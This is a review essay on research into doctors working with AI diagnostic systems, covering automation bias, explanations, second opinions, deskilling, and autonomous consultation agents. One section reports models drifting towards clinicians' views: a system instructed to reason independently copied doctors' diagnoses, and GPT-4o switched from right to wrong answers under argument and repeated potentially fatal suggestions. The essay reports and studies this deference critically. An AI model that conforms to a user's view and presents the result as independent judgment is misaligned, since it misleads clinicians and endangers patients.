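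Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted both kinds of mistake. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system that the researchers built on the open model Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own. The published counts give this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

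| Before the doctor saw the advice | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and model both right | 473 | 467 |
| Doctor right, model wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Doctor wrong, model right | 171 | 110 |
| Doctor and model both wrong | 44 | 0 |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice, but CORA's own answers were right 87.5% of the time (644 of 736 decisions). Doctors rejected 36% of the advice that would have corrected them (61 of 171) and accepted 35% of the advice that would have misled them (17 of 48). The rates were almost the same, but because CORA was usually right, doctors lost 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice and only 17 by accepting bad advice. In the break-even formula, their rescue rate was 34% and their harmful override rate was 10%, a ratio of about 3. They needed a ratio of 7 to match CORA.

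The doctors might have treated a colleague's advice the same way, so this pattern does not prove that they distrusted computers. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five hospital physicians rated answers to real questions about their patients. Their median satisfaction with models' answers was 4 out of 5, both when they knew a model had written them and when the researchers hid the source. The sample was very small and the questions differed between the two stages, but there is no sign that the physicians marked answers down for coming from a model. Their satisfaction also did not depend on whether the literature the answers cited was accurate or relevant.

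Doctors may instead find it hard to tell how good a model is. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, asked 37 physicians to judge models' and doctors' analyses of nine cases. The physicians saw models with higher scores on standard medical tests as more capable, but the gain in perceived capability shrank as scores rose. A doctor who sees little difference between a good model and an excellent one has little reason to defer more to the excellent one. But the physicians may have been right, and the tests may measure things that matter less in practice.

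#### What expertise changes

Expertise helps a doctor resist bad advice, as the mammography results show, because she has better grounds for judging it. But confidence in her own judgment can lead her to reject good advice when the model is more accurate than she is. This is most likely with rare diseases, which even a specialist may never have seen.

In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders to doctors and to PULSE, a medical model that searches the research literature. One senior specialist listed the right diagnosis first in 66% of cases, PULSE in 57%, and junior specialists in 35% on average. Five of the junior specialists then reconsidered their answers after seeing PULSE's. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their mistakes, and all five improved overall,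 although they sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one. PULSE was wrong in 43% of cases, so the junior specialists' rejection of right advice explains only some of their remaining mistakes.

The senior specialist did not take part in this second stage, so the evidence that experts are more likely to reject good advice comes from research on algorithms in general. This tendency may be weaker with language models.

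### Citations, explanations and displayed uncertainty

In principle, a doctor who can see the grounds for a model's answer should accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues tested this by showing doctors the passages that CORA cited and asking whether each one supported the answer.

When the model was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors adopted the model's answer in 93 of 121 decisions (77%) if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if they saw no support. When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 decisions (35%) if they saw support for the model's answer, and in 23 of 25 (92%) if they saw none.

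Judging the citations was still useful, because the model was right on 93% of questions where most raters found a supporting citation and 66% of questions where they did not. The dangerous citations were passages about the right disease or drug that did not establish the answer. For example, a paragraph on tramadol in kidney failure may be accurate without showing that tramadol made this woman drowsy.

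The figures on resisting wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not vary the citations at random, so doctors may have read the model's sources more generously because they already found its answer convincing.

#### Reasons can persuade without helping

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists were randomly assigned to work without a model or with one of three forms of GPT-4 output: a bare answer, a list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), much more than the other two forms did.

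Radiologists were misled most often when the model listed five possible diagnoses. When the leading diagnosis was wrong, they gave it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. They gave the wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when the model provided only an answer, and 30% of the time when it provided step-by-step reasoning. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

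Step-by-step reasoning mainly made radiologists readier to accept right advice. The researchers conclude that it helps doctors catch errors, which is true in comparison with the list, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave a bare answer (75%), which accounts for some of the benefit. Among cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

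Bokov and colleagues describe a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations. Bokov and colleagues also cite work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians were more likely to agree with a diagnosis when a language model explained it, even though the explanations contained errors.

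*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a similar result. Physicians diagnosed each case first on their own, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their second attempts were often no better than their first or were worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help. Yet they tended to rate these answers neutrally or negatively, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong without being able to correct it. The estimates are very imprecise, so the size of the effect is unknown.

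#### Showing how sure the software is

Lester tested the effect of showing an AI's uncertainty to 30 American pharmacists, who checked whether the pills in a photograph matched the prescription. The AI was an image classifier rather than a language model. Half saw only its verdict on features such as colour and shape, while the other half also saw a chart of how sure it was. Each pharmacist checked 100 prescriptions with the AI and 100 without it. The table shows how often they made the right decision.

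| AI's advice | No AI | Advice only | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly approves the pills | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rightly rejects the pills | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly approves the pills | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrongly rejects the pills | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Showing the AI's uncertainty reduced the harm from wrong advice, but it also made pharmacists less likely to accept correctly filled prescriptions when the AI was right. Overall, pharmacists made the right decision 94.2% of the time with AI advice alone, 93.1% when the AI also showed its uncertainty, and 91.3% without AI. A pharmacy might still prefer to show the uncertainty, since an unnecessary second check takes a few seconds and the wrong pills can injure someone.

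There is little evidence for its most important benefit. Each pharmacist saw only two prescriptions that the AI wrongly approved, so each group made 30 decisions on them. The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is therefore two decisions.

It is also unclear how well the method would work with language models. Lester's classifier produced 50 slightly different predictions for each photograph, and the chart showed how much they varied. When a language model's answer includes the words "fairly confident", they may not be based on any measurement. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that language models are poor at identifying which of their answers people should distrust.

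### An opinion from each side

Another approach is to have the doctor and the model each form an opinion, then compare the two opinions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 American doctors between December 2024 and January 2025. They used a version of GPT-4 customised with a long set of instructions, without further training.

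The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to consult the model before or after writing their own opinions. The 43 doctors in the model-second group worked through each case with their usual resources, wrote their answers, and then pasted the case and those answers into the system. The 27 in the model-first group pasted in the case and read the model's opinion before writing their own. The system could then produce a table showing where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Doctors could discuss the case with the system before submitting their final answers.

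The time limit, cases and scoring were the same as in the first GPT-4 trial, in which access to the ordinary chatbot barely raised scores. Doctors averaged 75% with their usual resources, 82% with the model second and 85% with the model first. The gains over usual resources were 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points (4.7 to 15), respectively.

The 75% is the model-second group's score on its first answers. The group's gain therefore compares the same doctors on the same cases before and after advice, so some of it could come from taking a second look. The 85% comes from different doctors.

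The paper gives two scores for the model alone, 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The abstract probably rounds the median, which the discussion gives as 89.5%, while the results give the mean. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but if so, the abstract compares the model's median with the doctors' means. The 87% is the fairer figure to compare with the doctors' scores. It was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used the model, but it comes from only 30 answers, too few to show that the model alone and these doctors were equally good.

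#### Which order was better

Overall scores in the two groups differed by 3.0 points, which could easily be due to chance because the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions.

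After doctors in the model-second group saw the model's opinion, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The rises were also larger, totaling 102 points on a four-point scale, while the falls totaled 13 points and all but one were by a single point. The average does not show those 12 falls, and the rubric did not measure how much harm a lost point might do to a patient.

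Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to their design. But no group in their trial used ordinary GPT-4, and their doctors had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The system also failed to display the comparison table in 10% of model-second cases. In another case, the model reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6 °F, then withdrew the claim when the doctor objected.

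Huang and colleagues also compared the two orders, with less clear results. Junior specialists who saw PULSE's output from the start listed the right diagnosis first in 45% to 60% of cases, compared with 48% to 56% for those who saw it after answering. Those who saw it from the start agreed with PULSE less often, the opposite of what we would expect if anchoring were the main influence. But only three specialists saw the output from the start and five saw it after answering, so individual differences could explain this.

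### The model's drift towards the clinician

Everett and colleagues had told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. When they read the transcripts, they suspected that it had not done so. To check, they took 58 transcripts from two of the cases, half from each group, and counted how many had all three of the doctor's diagnoses in the system's supposedly independent list.

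When the model had seen the doctor's answers, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had seen only the case, its list contained all three of a comparable doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time. Recommended next steps overlapped completely 52% of the time when the model had seen the doctor's answers and 24% of the time when it had not. The difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss, although the researchers decided on this analysis after the trial and it covers only two cases.

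This drift weakens a second opinion because agreement is only informative if the two opinions are independent. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases and a model in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 56 cases and both wrong in six. Even if they make the same mistake in all six, a diagnosis they agree on will be right in 56 of 62 cases, or 90%. If the model repeats the doctor's diagnosis, they will agree every time but be right in only 70% of cases, and the doctor will feel more confident without being any more likely to be right.

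#### How far clinician input changes the answer

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations, first without notes and then with notes from an imaginary doctor. Expert notes included the correct diagnosis among several possibilities, while misleading notes left it out and proposed unhelpful or dangerous next steps. The researchers still told the models to do their own analysis.

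With expert notes, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain came from copying, since the notes contained the answer. With misleading notes, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the doctor's potentially fatal suggestions at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

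Lopez and colleagues then had the imaginary doctor argue against the model's diagnosis. The doctor argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible alternative if the model had chosen correctly.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-80B without extended reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
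| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

Like human reviewers, the models had difficulty telling right advice from wrong. GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost any argument, so its agreement was little evidence that the argument was correct. GPT-5 with extended reasoning rarely abandoned a right answer but also rejected most good corrections. Newer models may behave differently from either, so a hospital would need to test the one it planned to use.

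When the imaginary doctor's notes began with a statement of uncertainty, GPT-5 without extended reasoning recovered the accuracy it had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert ones, but this did not reliably stop it from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Another remedy was to run a model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the helpful ones.

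A simpler precaution is to keep the doctor's opinion out of the model's input until the model has answered. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that readily change their answers to match the doctor's. But a doctor who reads the model's answer first may anchor on it. Software could avoid both problems by running the model on the case alone and hiding the result until the doctor has recorded her own view. The kidney trial did this, yet its participants still ignored many correct suggestions, so independent opinions don't guarantee that a doctor will choose well between them.

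### Loss of clinical skill

Automation bias affects a decision while advice is on the screen, whereas deskilling would show up once the advice is gone.

Researchers have reported deskilling in colonoscopy, where the task was largely visual. The doctor searches video of the bowel for growths, and the software marks suspicious areas as they appear. A doctor who gets used to the marks may search less carefully without them.

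Diagnosis with a language model uses different skills from colonoscopy, such as deciding what to ask, thinking of possible explanations and weighing them against each other. These skills could plausibly fade too, because a doctor who always starts from a model's list gets less practice at making her own. But she still has to weigh the list against the patient's case, which may keep some of those skills in use. The colonoscopy findings make deskilling a reasonable concern for language models, but they can't show how quickly or how much doctors' skills would decline.

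The trials in this section were too short to show whether using a model erodes doctors' skills. Chanda and colleagues expected their session to take 20 to 30 minutes, Everett and colleagues gave doctors an hour, and the doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes. To measure deskilling, researchers would have to test doctors without a model, let them use one for months, and test them again without it. They would also need a comparison group without the model, in case skills changed for some other reason.

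Trainees might never acquire the skill. Residents who used PULSE from the start of each case named the right diagnosis first in 49% to 62% of cases, compared with an average of 23% for residents working alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a system could speed up training by exposing doctors to rare diseases. It may, but the residents could see PULSE's answers, and nobody tested how well they did without it afterwards. A teaching hospital could test this by regularly giving trainees a few cases to solve alone, which would also show whether they could recognise a model's mistakes.

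## Models that conduct the consultation, alone or with later review

In most of the tests described so far, somebody had already gathered the facts of the case. A model that conducts the consultation has to gather them itself. Suppose the invented 76-year-old woman with kidney disease tells the model in a chat that she feels sleepy and muddled. The model must find out that she takes tramadol, and ask about fever, falls and how much she has been drinking. It must decide which tests are worth doing, revise its diagnosis if the results don't fit, and choose a treatment suited to her reduced kidney function. It must also recognise when to stop asking questions, because a drowsy patient may need an ambulance.

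An early mistake carries through the rest of the consultation. If the model never asks about tramadol, it can reason correctly from the information it has and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

### Talking to patients

The *JAMA* article on autonomous AI cited Google's AMIE as evidence that models are better than doctors at getting information from patients. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, 2025) built AMIE on PaLM 2 and trained it partly on simulated consultations. In these, AMIE interviewed an AI patient and revised its replies after automated criticism.

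In a test similar to those medical schools give students, actors playing patients worked through 159 scenarios by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 78% of scenarios and the doctors' in 66%. The right diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 90% of scenarios and among the doctors' in 76%. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The format probably helped AMIE, since few doctors are used to consulting by typing.

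To find the source of AMIE's lead, Tu and colleagues then gave it the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked for a diagnosis. According to an automated grader, AMIE did about as well from the doctors' conversations as from its own, and better than the doctors had. Apparently the doctors had drawn out the useful facts as well as AMIE had, but AMIE interpreted them better. This undercuts the *JAMA* article's use of the study, because although raters preferred AMIE's interviews, those interviews produced no more diagnostically useful information than the doctors' did.

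A later version of AMIE could also interpret skin photographs, heart tracings and clinical documents that patients sent during the chat. Its top three diagnoses included the right one in 80% of simulated consultations, compared with 68% for 19 primary care doctors. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is also well behind current models.

#### When the public supplies the history

Unlike a real patient, an actor has a script containing the facts of the case. In a fully simulated test, Tu and colleagues found that AMIE's diagnoses became less accurate when the AI patient had poor English. The Oxford study that Wachter cites found a much larger problem with ordinary chatbots, although its participants were describing somebody else's symptoms.

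The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a later AMIE study, cites automated tests in which general-purpose models diagnosed far less accurately when they had to collect the information than when they read a finished case. The supplement also calls these models' ability to collect information "hotly debated". AMIE had special training in interviewing, so its results may not apply to a general chatbot. AMIE has also interviewed real patients under live supervision in a feasibility study at an American medical centre.

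A model may give an unsafe answer even when the patient's question is clear. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Draelos and colleagues, who put 222 patient questions to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the model. GPT-4o and Llama3-70B, the only two models whose versions are named, date from 2024, so current models may well have lower rates.

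### Choosing tests in an emergency department

Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested MIRA, an agent that had to request information before it could use it. MIRA works inside an electronic health record (Science Media Centre Spain, *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*). It ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024.

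The researchers used 574 past emergency cases from an American hospital database, covering eight diagnoses. They placed the records in a closed copy of a hospital system and generated each patient's side of the conversation from the discharge summary. Ten doctors worked on 311 of the cases for comparison. The agent diagnosed 87.8% correctly and the doctors 78.1%.

The agent also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the doctors. Both figures are low, and a correctly diagnosed patient can still come to harm if nobody orders a procedure she needs.

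The doctors came from internal medicine, radiology, and blood and cancer medicine, so specialists in emergency medicine might have done better. The simulated patient's story also came from a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after learning what was wrong, so the simulated patient could give a clearer account than the real one probably gave on arrival.

Newer models do slightly better on similar cases. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 551 cases from the same database, covering seven diagnoses. Each agent began with the patient's main complaint and then asked questions, requested examinations and tests, and could prescribe medicines. GPT-5.2 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases. Qwen-3.5, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, reached it in 90.0%.

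The remaining errors may be due as much to the records as to the models. When physicians reviewed 181 of the cases without knowing which diagnosis came from the agent, they accepted both the agent's diagnosis and the recorded one in 81.8%. In another 4.4% they accepted only the agent's, so a model would have to reproduce the hospital's mistakes to score 100% on these cases.

#### Second opinions on real emergency cases

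*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 real emergency department cases. At triage, the first assessment after arrival, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases. The physician figure was 55.3%.

This is a harder test than a tidy vignette because at triage nobody yet knows which details will matter. But the lead was nine cases out of 76. If the two sets of answers were independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Both sets concerned the same patients, so the evidence is probably somewhat stronger than that.

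The model was also giving a second opinion on text that hospital staff had written. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that it did not question the patient or see any scans. The result shows that o1 could interpret a sparse record well, but not that it could have collected the facts in that record or that anyone would have been safer if it had acted on its answer.

### Care over several visits

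Managing a long-term illness means checking whether a treatment worked and changing it if it did not. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) rebuilt AMIE for this purpose using Gemini 1.5 Flash and divided the work between two agents.

The first agent talks to the patient and replies within seconds. It keeps a running summary of the patient's history, likely diagnoses and current plan across visits. The second agent works more slowly in the background. It searches a library of 627 guideline documents, drafts four plans, and merges them into one after reading the full text of about six relevant guidelines. Each recommendation can cite the guideline behind it, so a reader can check the source.

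Actors played 100 patients over three visits each, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care doctors, who could consult the same library as AMIE. In the earlier version of the study, specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 88% of cases at the first visit and the doctors' in 74%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at the second and third visits. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives first-visit figures of 95% and 72% for the version published in *Nature* in 2026.

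AMIE and the doctors differed most clearly in the precision of their treatment recommendations. Specialists found AMIE's precise enough in 94% of first visits and the doctors' in 67%, and the gap was about 20 points at later visits. A plan with the drug, dose and duration is easier to carry out than "start a blood pressure medicine", even when the plan is wrong. The doctors did slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests on later visits, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

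The study's design favoured close adherence to guidelines. The researchers wrote each scenario around two guidelines from the library, and several measures concerned choosing, following or citing them. Many patients had more than one disease or gave inconsistent information, which made the task more realistic. But a real patient on twelve medicines may need a doctor to depart from a guideline, and applying guidelines too rigidly was one of the most common failures in the NHS evaluation.

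Palepu and colleagues also wrote a 600-question test on medicines, and pharmacists corrected the questions. On the easier questions, AMIE scored 73.8% and the doctors 67.4% when both could look up the drug. AMIE also did better than the doctors on the harder questions. Getting about a quarter of the easier questions wrong with reference material available is a poor result for a system that might prescribe alone. The underlying model dates from 2024, though, and a newer one would probably do better.

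### What models leave out

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured the harm a plan can cause through what it recommends and what it omits. They took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, changed details to protect the patients, and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response. Three physicians rated each option for its benefit and for the harm of wrongly doing it or wrongly leaving it out.

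In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue the cancer drug nivolumab after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose, contacting her cancer doctor and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the next infusion more slowly, after drugs to dampen a reaction.

In the 2026 revision of the study, Wu and colleagues report results for 20 language models and four medical tools that search the literature before answering. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four medical tools had the lowest error rates. In an earlier version, which covered 31 models, the maximum rate of severe harm was 22.2%.

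Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases. Compared with that, the worst system reduced the share of cases with potential severe harm by about a third, and the best by more than nine-tenths. Being safer than inaction matters for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but it is a weak standard for one who could see a specialist this week.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The kidney patient's plan might correctly stop her tramadol but leave out a blood test or advice to her daughter on when to call an ambulance. A doctor reviewing the plan can see a wrong dose but has to think of the missing blood test herself, and if the model acts alone, the omission may go unnoticed.

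Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring was strict about omissions. An automated grader looked for each action in the model's text and often counted it as missing if it was only implied. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have added without being told. But an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, which would tend to lower the severe-harm rates. The researchers say that their results describe performance on the chosen cases and should not be read as rates of injury in practice.

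*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from wrong actions. The six models it tested had average scores of 0.79 to 2.28 for omissions and no more than 0.61 for harmful actions. Anthropic's Opus had the lowest omission score, but Opus also graded the answers, so its rank is less reliable than the general pattern.

#### Doctors and models omit different things

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 American physicians in April 2026. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with ordinary references, but below many of the models.

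The physicians sent GPT-5.4 an average of only 1.8 messages in the cases where they consulted it. In the transcripts, it often suggested an appropriate step that the physician then left out. When the researchers added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the physicians' plans, the combined plans scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's suggestions alone. The score also penalised inappropriate recommendations, so the gain did not come simply from longer plans.

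A second model can also look for omissions. Review by a different company's model improved scores by 2.6 points more than self-review did, though the choice of final reviewer mattered more. But when Zhang and colleagues added an AI critic to one of their diagnostic agents, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.1%.

### Keeping several diagnoses open

Early in a consultation, a clinician has to keep several explanations in mind. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 published teaching cases that revealed the facts in stages. At each stage, the model answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis or treatment.

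The models did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at listing possible diagnoses, where failure rates often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early and should not make decisions for patients without supervision.

That failure rate overstates how poor the lists were, because a model failed a question unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A list with four of the five right diagnoses counted the same as a list with none. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, which suggests that many of the failed lists were nearly right. The strict scoring may also explain why Bokov and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with newer models better at listing diagnoses than at choosing between them. Their graders did not require an exact match to an answer key.

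Rao and colleagues also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings. This made the comparison of the basic models fair, but it makes the results a less reliable guide to how they would perform in normal use. The cases were already public, so some models may have seen the answers in training, which could have raised their scores.

Revising an opinion is a separate ability from forming one. SCT-Bench, a set of 750 questions, tests revision by giving a possible diagnosis, adding a new fact, and asking whether the diagnosis has become more or less likely. For example, the kidney patient's drowsiness might suggest an infection, and the new fact might be a test that shows no sign of one. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and the model scores well if its judgment shifts about as far as theirs.

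According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a model can get nearly every multiple-choice knowledge question right and still do poorly on SCT-Bench. Lopez and colleagues found a similar weakness when an imaginary doctor argued with the models. In a consultation without a clinician, new facts would come from the patient or test results, and nobody else would notice if the model gave them too much or too little weight.

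### A doctor's review after the conversation

In asynchronous oversight, a model conducts the interview, and a doctor reviews the case later and makes the decision. This is a form of co-pilot mode in which the doctor doesn't have to be online during the chat. By contrast, the health company Alan has a doctor rate every reply from its chat agent within 15 minutes, so the number of conversations depends on how many doctors are available then.

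Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a version of AMIE for this arrangement, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. It works in several steps:

1. AMIE takes a general history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to tell them apart. It moves on when it has enough information or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
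2. A second agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice, such as a diagnosis or a recommended test.
3. AMIE summarises what the patient has told it, asks for corrections, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.
4. A third agent writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
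5. A doctor reads the note beside the full transcript, edits anything she disagrees with, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

If the kidney patient asks whether her drowsiness could be a stroke, AMIE is supposed to acknowledge her worry without giving an opinion. This protects her from an unchecked diagnosis, but the system then needs a quick way to get her urgent help, because a review the next day would be too late if she is having a stroke.

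#### Comparison with clinicians under the same limits

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors playing 60 patients. Each patient also consulted an early-career primary care doctor and either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant (both diagnose and treat many conditions, often with some supervision by a doctor). These clinicians had to follow AMIE's rules, withholding advice and writing a note for review. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had taken the history, and independent physicians rated the results.

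| | AMIE | Primary care doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Cases where edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

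AMIE made the best diagnoses and asked about more of the warning signs, though it still did not ask about more than a third of them. A good clinician would not necessarily ask about every sign on the list. Raters found no consultation in which AMIE had definitely given individual advice, but they were unsure about 10% of consultations, including one in which it suggested keeping a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

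The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians. None of them had trained for this way of working, and doctors in particular learn to test a diagnosis as they ask questions and to discuss it with the patient. In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) warn against concluding that AMIE is better than clinicians. The trial also had no group of doctors conducting normal consultations from start to finish, which is the comparison a clinic would want.

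#### Review time

Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing one of AMIE's cases than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times come from the earlier AMIE study with 159 scenarios, so this is a comparison between two experiments. The saving may also be smaller in an ordinary clinic, because talking to patients is probably quicker than typing.

AMIE's notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes because they were wordier. The reviewing doctors also found the work mentally demanding. Some wanted to contact the patient themselves or arrange more urgent care, but the software offered few ways to do either.

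#### What the edits did

The reviewing doctors' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in four of 60 cases (6.7%), lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left the quality of the other 43 unchanged. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The pattern was less pronounced for plans.

The edits were more useful when the first draft was worse, as the break-even formula predicts. They improved the diagnosis in 20% of the cases handled by primary care doctors and 16.7% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

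Some of the apparent damage may come from the way raters judged the notes. Doctors often shortened AMIE's notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, and a rater may have marked a note down for missing them even though the patient's care would have been the same. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that reviewers and raters had different purposes in mind for the notes, such as billing, communication with the patient or a record for the next doctor. But the raters also approved of the reviewers' decisions in only half of AMIE's cases. When they disapproved, it was usually because they thought the doctor had not edited the notes appropriately.

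Review did help when AMIE's notes misreported what the patient had said, which happened about as often as in the clinicians' notes. In one case, AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right of the abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The reviewing doctors consistently corrected such mistakes, probably because they had the transcript beside the note. The transcript would not help them in the same way if AMIE had failed to ask a question.

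Doctors may do better when they start with their own plan and use the model to improve it. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* cites a study in which general cardiologists used AMIE on complex heart cases. Their plans improved in 64% of cases and got worse in 3%. The cases were outside the doctors' specialist expertise, which left more for AMIE to add, so starting with their own plan may explain only part of the improvement.

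### Passing on only the doubtful cases

If review adds little to a model's best answers, a clinic could review only the others. In selective handover, the model handles a case alone when its confidence is above a set threshold and passes the rest to a clinician. This requires a confidence measure that separates right answers from wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared several measures for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, using GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on their 551 emergency cases. The measures included the probability the model assigned to the words of its diagnosis and the amount of hedging language. The best measure was consistency, which they calculated by running the model five times on each case and measuring how similar the diagnoses were. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time. For word probability,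 the figure was about 75%.

With a consistency threshold of 0.90, the model kept 49.4% of cases and diagnosed 98.9% of those correctly. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Cases | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the model | 272 | 269 | 3 |
| Passed to a doctor | 279 | 230 | 49 |

The doctor would see about half the patients and 49 of the 52 errors. Suppose that, like the reviewer in the earlier example, she corrects 40% of the model's errors and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If she reviews only the cases passed to her, accuracy rises from 90.6% to about 92.9%. If she reviews all 551, it rises only to 91.6%, because in the cases the model would have kept, she would correct about one error and introduce about eight.

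These results depend on only three mistakes in 272 kept cases, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. It could also be lower than measured, because some confident "errors" in the study were faults in the answer key. In one case the model repeatedly diagnosed an inflamed fatty tag on the bowel, which agreed with the scan report, but the hospital's coding system had no code for that condition and the record listed diverticulitis.

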